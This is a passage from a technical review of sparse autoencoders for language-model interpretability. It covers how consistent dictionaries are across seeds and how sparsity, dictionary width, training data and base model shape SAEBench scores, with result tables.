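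Another approach orders the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that trains progressively longer prefixes of the latents to each reconstruct the activation, so fewer rearrangements give the same loss. HierarchicalTopK, which imposes a related constraint across sparsity levels, raised the stable share from 0.52 to 0.72 but lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876. Nesting does not always help. Matryoshka also trains on prefixes, but Song and colleagues found it less consistent than BatchTopK in their experiments.

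Weight regularization penalizes the SAE's squared weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders*, this raised the share of live latents that met the strict rule from under 2% to about 35% for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The number of shared latents grew less, because the penalty killed about 90% of all latents. At k = 40, live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, while shared ones rose from at most 330 to about 600. The authors suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. The starting share of under 2% is also strangely low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose measured with the same rule, so some of the gain may be specific to this training recipe.

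Pooling latents across seeds has given the best results so far. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. They initialized a new SAE with these and trained it for another 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. Its automated interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Its scores on three other SAEBench tests changed by less than 0.02, which is within the evaluation noise Chanin measured for them.

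Pooling requires training several SAEs to produce one, though a modest number is enough. The final training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, so the reconstruction loss seems to favor some directions that vary with the seed. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same short time.

### The case for reporting consistency

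Song and colleagues want every SAE paper to report how well its dictionaries agree across seeds. They argue that researchers put a great deal of effort into interpreting latents and can reuse those interpretations for a new SAE only if the same latents come back. Consistency also matters when a group publishes latents from an SAE trained on private data, because outsiders can't retrain it to check.

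They support the proposal with a theorem from older work on sparse coding. Suppose no two combinations of at most k latents produce the same vector, and the SAE reconstructs a sufficiently varied data set without error. Then any two dictionaries that meet these conditions can differ only in the order and scale of their latents. The 20 features in a plane break the first condition, because many different pairs of them add up to the same vector. The theorem also requires an extreme amount of varied data, about 10¹³³ vectors for 16,384 latents and k = 20. It shows that wide dictionaries can in principle be unique, but it doesn't guarantee this for a real SAE.

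Song and colleagues had a language model describe matched latents from two TopK SAEs and rate how similar the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. So latents with similar directions usually have similar meanings, at least as a language model describes them.

Low consistency between SAEs doesn't necessarily mean that they missed the true features. In an artificial test with 80 true features and 160 latents, SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their consistency with each other was only 0.77. The extra latents gave each run several good ways to represent the same feature. High consistency can also mislead, because an ordinary loss rewards feature absorption whatever the seed. Two SAEs could agree on a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short".

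Paulo and Belrose conclude from the disagreement between seeds that an SAE is one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, without assuming that a single correct list of features exists. Reporting consistency is compatible with that view, since readers can then see which features depend on the run. The consistency score is meaningful only if the runs start from different weights. Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between dictionaries throughout training, because a distance that starts high and falls is evidence that the data are making the runs converge.

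## The effect of sparsity, dictionary size and training data

L0, dictionary width and the number of training tokens affect both a sparse autoencoder's scores and its latents, sometimes more than changing the architecture does. The size of these effects often depends on the architecture.

### How a low L0 mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a right L0 for a given base model and dictionary width, and that an SAE trained below it learns the wrong features. Papers that introduce a new design, however, usually plot reconstruction error against L0 as if any reasonably low L0 were as good as another.

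To see why, suppose there are two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%, so an input contains 1.2 features on average. The SAE has two latents, but only one can fire at a time.

A correct dictionary gives each feature its own latent. It reconstructs the first feature perfectly when that feature appears alone. When both appear, it has to leave one out, which gives an error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

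If the first latent is instead a 60:40 mix of the first and second features, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 on inputs with only the first feature, but falls from 1 to 0.08 on inputs with both. The average error falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.08, or about 0.15, so training pushes the latent towards the mix. The SAE can remove the error entirely by keeping the first latent pure and pointing the second at the sum of the two features, but then no latent represents the second feature alone.

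Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for a simplified TopK SAE without offsets. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training moves away from it.

They tested this with five artificial features, an average of two of which were active at a time. They started a BatchTopK SAE from the correct dictionary but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. When one feature tended to appear with the other four, the latents for those four each picked up some of it, and when it tended to be absent in their presence, they picked up a negative amount. Similarly, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Uncorrelated features did not mix in this experiment, although the proof doesn't require correlation. This may be because the trained SAE had offsets, which could cover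 the average contribution of the features it left out.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 (4.88), even though every latent in the trained SAE was wrong to some extent. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, so setting L0 too high did less damage in this test than setting it too low.

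In SAEBench, architectures differ most clearly on reconstruction when L0 is below 100. If the right L0 is higher than that, an architecture could reconstruct better in that range by mixing features more effectively.

### Estimating the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions in one dictionary:

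c = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i, j

If two latents each contain some of the same extra feature, in amounts γ_i and γ_j, that feature adds γ_i γ_j to their similarity. If both amounts are 0.3, two directions that should be at right angles have a similarity of 0.09. More mixing should therefore raise c. In the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0.

On language models, the measure c is more useful for ruling out a bad L0 than for finding the best one. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.2-1B, c has a clear minimum, but on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. In both cases, c rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200, which is also roughly the L0 at which sparse probing with 16 latents works best. Most of the public SAEs the researchers surveyed have an L0 below 100.

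The best L0 also depends on the width. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average. If a narrow and a wide SAE are compared at the same L0, one may therefore be further from its best L0 than the other.

As L0 rises above the right value, BatchTopK gets worse faster than JumpReLU, probably because a BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all its latents after training, while JumpReLU learns one for each. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU's thresholds became more varied as L0 rose, which fits this explanation. But the two designs also had different learning rates and different losses for reviving dead latents, so the activation rule may not explain the whole difference.

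### How the rankings change with L0

SAEBench covers L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, and no value is best for every test. Karvonen and colleagues report that a low L0 often helps automated interpretability, while a higher L0 improves reconstruction and reduces absorption. RAVEL and TPP scores were best above 400, and sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peak at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is lower than the roughly 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* favors for Gemma.

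At high L0, most designs no longer differ much in reconstruction quality, and Matryoshka often loses its lead. ReLU-L1, which is usually last, scores best on one test, sparse probing with one latent, when it has 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200.

More recently, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, where they trained ReLU-L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on three base models. They mainly studied training data, but they also published scores for different widths and L0 values. On Gemma-2-2B, their five ReLU-L1 SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 all scored between 0.806 and 0.819 on this test. The other three designs, at an L0 of about 80 or 160, scored between 0.709 and 0.782. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain the higher ReLU-L1 scores, since all five fell in a narrow range, but the designs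 were not compared at equal L0.

### Wider dictionaries

Widening an SAE from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improves reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design in SAEBench, but makes most designs worse at separating concepts. Absorption increases for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fall for most designs, but Matryoshka's generally rise, and ReLU-L1's rise from a very low base between 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

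SCR still declined in wider SAEs when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500. They checked this because a fixed number of latents is a smaller part of a wider SAE. They suspect that wide dictionaries split general latents into narrow ones, which the nested loss discourages. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU, reconstruction and interpretability also improve with width up to a million latents, while absorption and SCR get worse.

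Absorption also increased much more for BatchTopK than for Matryoshka in the newer experiments. At an L0 of 80 on Gemma, going from 16,000 to 65,000 latents raised BatchTopK's absorption rate from 0.09 to 0.25, and Matryoshka's from 0.01 to 0.02. This time, however, Matryoshka's SCR score fell as width increased, from 0.46 to 0.43 at an L0 of 80 and from 0.44 to 0.35 at an L0 of 160.

Both studies trained wide and narrow SAEs on the same number of tokens. Wide SAEs probably need more, so some of the apparent effect of width could be due to insufficient training.

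Width also changes which latents an SAE contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They used a method they call stitching. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. If the similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel and added it to the smaller SAE. Otherwise, they swapped it for its counterpart or counterparts.

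In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) had no close match in the SAE with 768 latents. For example, the larger SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding these novel latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information that it had missed. Some of the mismatches could come from the seed rather than the width.

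Many of the other latents were not simply copies or finer versions of the old ones, and some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each color and each shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so only one has to fire. As in the two-feature example, the SAE needs one fewer active latent but no longer represents the features separately.

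They found such combinations by training a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE's 2,304 parts were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. A wider dictionary therefore adds new features and also replaces some general latents with combinations, so two SAEs of the same design can describe the same activations at different levels of detail.

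### The base model

Matryoshka's lead on SCR depends on the base model and is absent on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work well.

The newer scores support that explanation. They all come from SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, and the table lists the scores for those with 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80.

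| Base model | BatchTopK, SCR | Matryoshka, SCR | BatchTopK, absorption | Matryoshka, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.06 | −0.15 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

On Pythia, Matryoshka's SCR scores were negative at all four combinations of width and L0, which means that removing the latents made the classifier worse. Every ReLU-L1 SAE scored above zero. Matryoshka leads again on Qwen3-8B, a much larger model. Its advantage on absorption appears on all three models in the table, so it seems to depend less on the base model than the SCR lead does.

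### Five million tokens or five hundred million

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. To make the smaller sets, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the base model's activation vectors.

Reconstruction needed little training data. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 on Gemma, loss recovered was 0.979 after 5 million tokens and 0.987 after 500 million. In SAEBench's own checkpoints, many of its metrics were also close to their final values by 50 million tokens.

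However, absorption increased with more training data for some designs and decreased for Matryoshka. These are the absorption rates on Gemma for SAEs with 65,000 latents. L0 was about 80 for the first three designs and slightly above 100 for ReLU-L1.

| Design | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| BatchTopK | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
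| ReLU-L1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The difference in absorption between BatchTopK and Matryoshka grows from less than 0.03 after 5 million training tokens to 0.23 after 500 million. This is what one would expect if absorption lowers the ordinary loss, so that training gradually increases it. The evidence is strong for ReLU-L1, where the increase in absorption is statistically significant over 12 settings. It is weaker for BatchTopK, because absorption did not rise at an L0 of 160 and the average change over four settings was not significant.

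The latents took longer to stabilize than the reconstruction did. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match each SAE's latents to those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of shared latents.

| Base model and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2 | 17 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU-L1 | 28 | 41 | 47 |
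| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU-L1 | 19 | 25 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU-L1 | 24 | 29 | 32 |

These percentages probably overstate how far the data alone determine the latents. The paper doesn't state whether the runs started from the same initial weights, but its examples suggest that they did. In two of its three example pairs of matched ReLU-L1 latents, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With separate initial weights, even one such coincidence would be very unlikely among thousands of latents.

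A shared initialization could favor ReLU-L1 more than BatchTopK. Dead latents stay near their initial directions, so they would match their counterparts in the other run and count as shared. The paper lists an auxiliary loss for BatchTopK but none for ReLU-L1, so ReLU-L1's 28% after only 5 million tokens may include latents that learned nothing. The shared initialization probably raised BatchTopK's score too, yet fewer than a third of its latents matched after 50 million tokens, when its reconstruction was almost as good as it would get.

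It is also unclear whether the cause is less data or less training. The authors report training for the same number of steps at every budget and using each selected vector only once. These can't both be true with a fixed batch size of 2,048, because five million vectors would last about 2,400 steps and the full set about 244,000.

The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. In a second set of runs, the researchers selected vectors that were as far apart as possible instead of choosing at random. This improved automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. It also changed the sparsity. At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE with a target L0 of 80 used 80 latents per token with random data but only 51 with the spread-out data. A lower L0 often helps interpretability, so sparsity may account for some of the improvement.

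### Learning rate, initialization and the cost of tuning

There is much less evidence on the other settings. SAEBench used the same learning rate for every architecture. A proper test would sweep the learning rate separately for each architecture, with several seeds, but no one seems to have published such a test.

Initialization and auxiliary losses matter mostly because they affect how many latents die. Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both found it important to initialize each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be parallel. Auxiliary losses can also interact with the architecture. In SynthSAEBench, for example, each Matryoshka prefix needed a separate auxiliary loss.

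The path an SAE's L0 takes during training can also matter. On data with a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, then gradually moved both to 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 never fully recovered. The two SAEs therefore ended up with different dictionaries despite having the same architecture and final L0.

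Designs also differ in how much tuning they need. Leask and colleagues call the compute-heavy search for JumpReLU's penalty weight a major drawback. With TopK or BatchTopK, which don't need this search, a researcher could use the same runs to train more seeds or find a better learning rate.

Newer versions of JumpReLU have narrowed this difference. Anthropic's version stayed near the true L0 of the artificial data over a wide range of penalty weights. The version in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments takes a target L0 directly, and on Gemma it reached 83 and 167 for targets of 80 and 160. Setting k does not always produce the intended L0 either. On Pythia, a BatchTopK SAE with 65,000 latents and k = 80 had an L0 of 268 when tested.

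### Architecture and hyperparameters in the same experiment

The scores from Ghosh and colleagues make it possible to compare architecture with two hyperparameters directly. Twelve of their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B cover every combination of three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), two target L0 values (80 and 160) and two widths (16,000 and 65,000), all trained on 500 million tokens. Dividing up the variance in their scores as in the 2019 study gives these shares, in per cent (rounding takes some rows to 101):

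| Metric | Design | L0 | Width | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 20 latents | 64 | 5 | 27 | 5 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 64 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Absorption | 40 | 20 | 17 | 23 |
| Automated interpretability | 37 | 41 | 5 | 17 |
| Loss recovered | 12 | 68 | 12 | 9 |
| RAVEL | 0 | 72 | 16 | 12 |

Architecture accounts for most of the variance in SCR scores but almost none in RAVEL scores, where the three architectures' averages are within 0.004 of each other. Doubling L0 raised the RAVEL score in all six pairs of otherwise matching SAEs, by 0.038 on average. SAEBench reports that Matryoshka SAEs lead on RAVEL, but these results do not reproduce that lead.

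Each combination has only one run, so the last column mixes seed noise with interactions. Pure noise would give the design a share of 18% on average, and L0 and width 9% each, so the small shares are weak evidence of an effect. The shares also depend on the settings included. Among the ReLU-L1 SAEs with 16,000 latents, the RAVEL score rises from 0.48 at an L0 of 84 to 0.64 at an L0 of about 1,300. A wider range of L0 would probably increase L0's share for the other designs too. Adding ReLU-L1 to the table would increase the design's share for absorption.

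The large remainder for absorption is mostly an interaction between architecture, sparsity and dictionary size. With 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80, the absorption rate is 0.25 for BatchTopK and 0.02 for Matryoshka. Doubling L0 reduces BatchTopK's rate to 0.08 and hardly changes Matryoshka's. With 16,000 latents and an L0 of 160, BatchTopK's rate is 0.025 and Matryoshka's is 0.022. At that setting, switching to Matryoshka barely reduces absorption but still raises the SCR score from 0.33 to 0.44.
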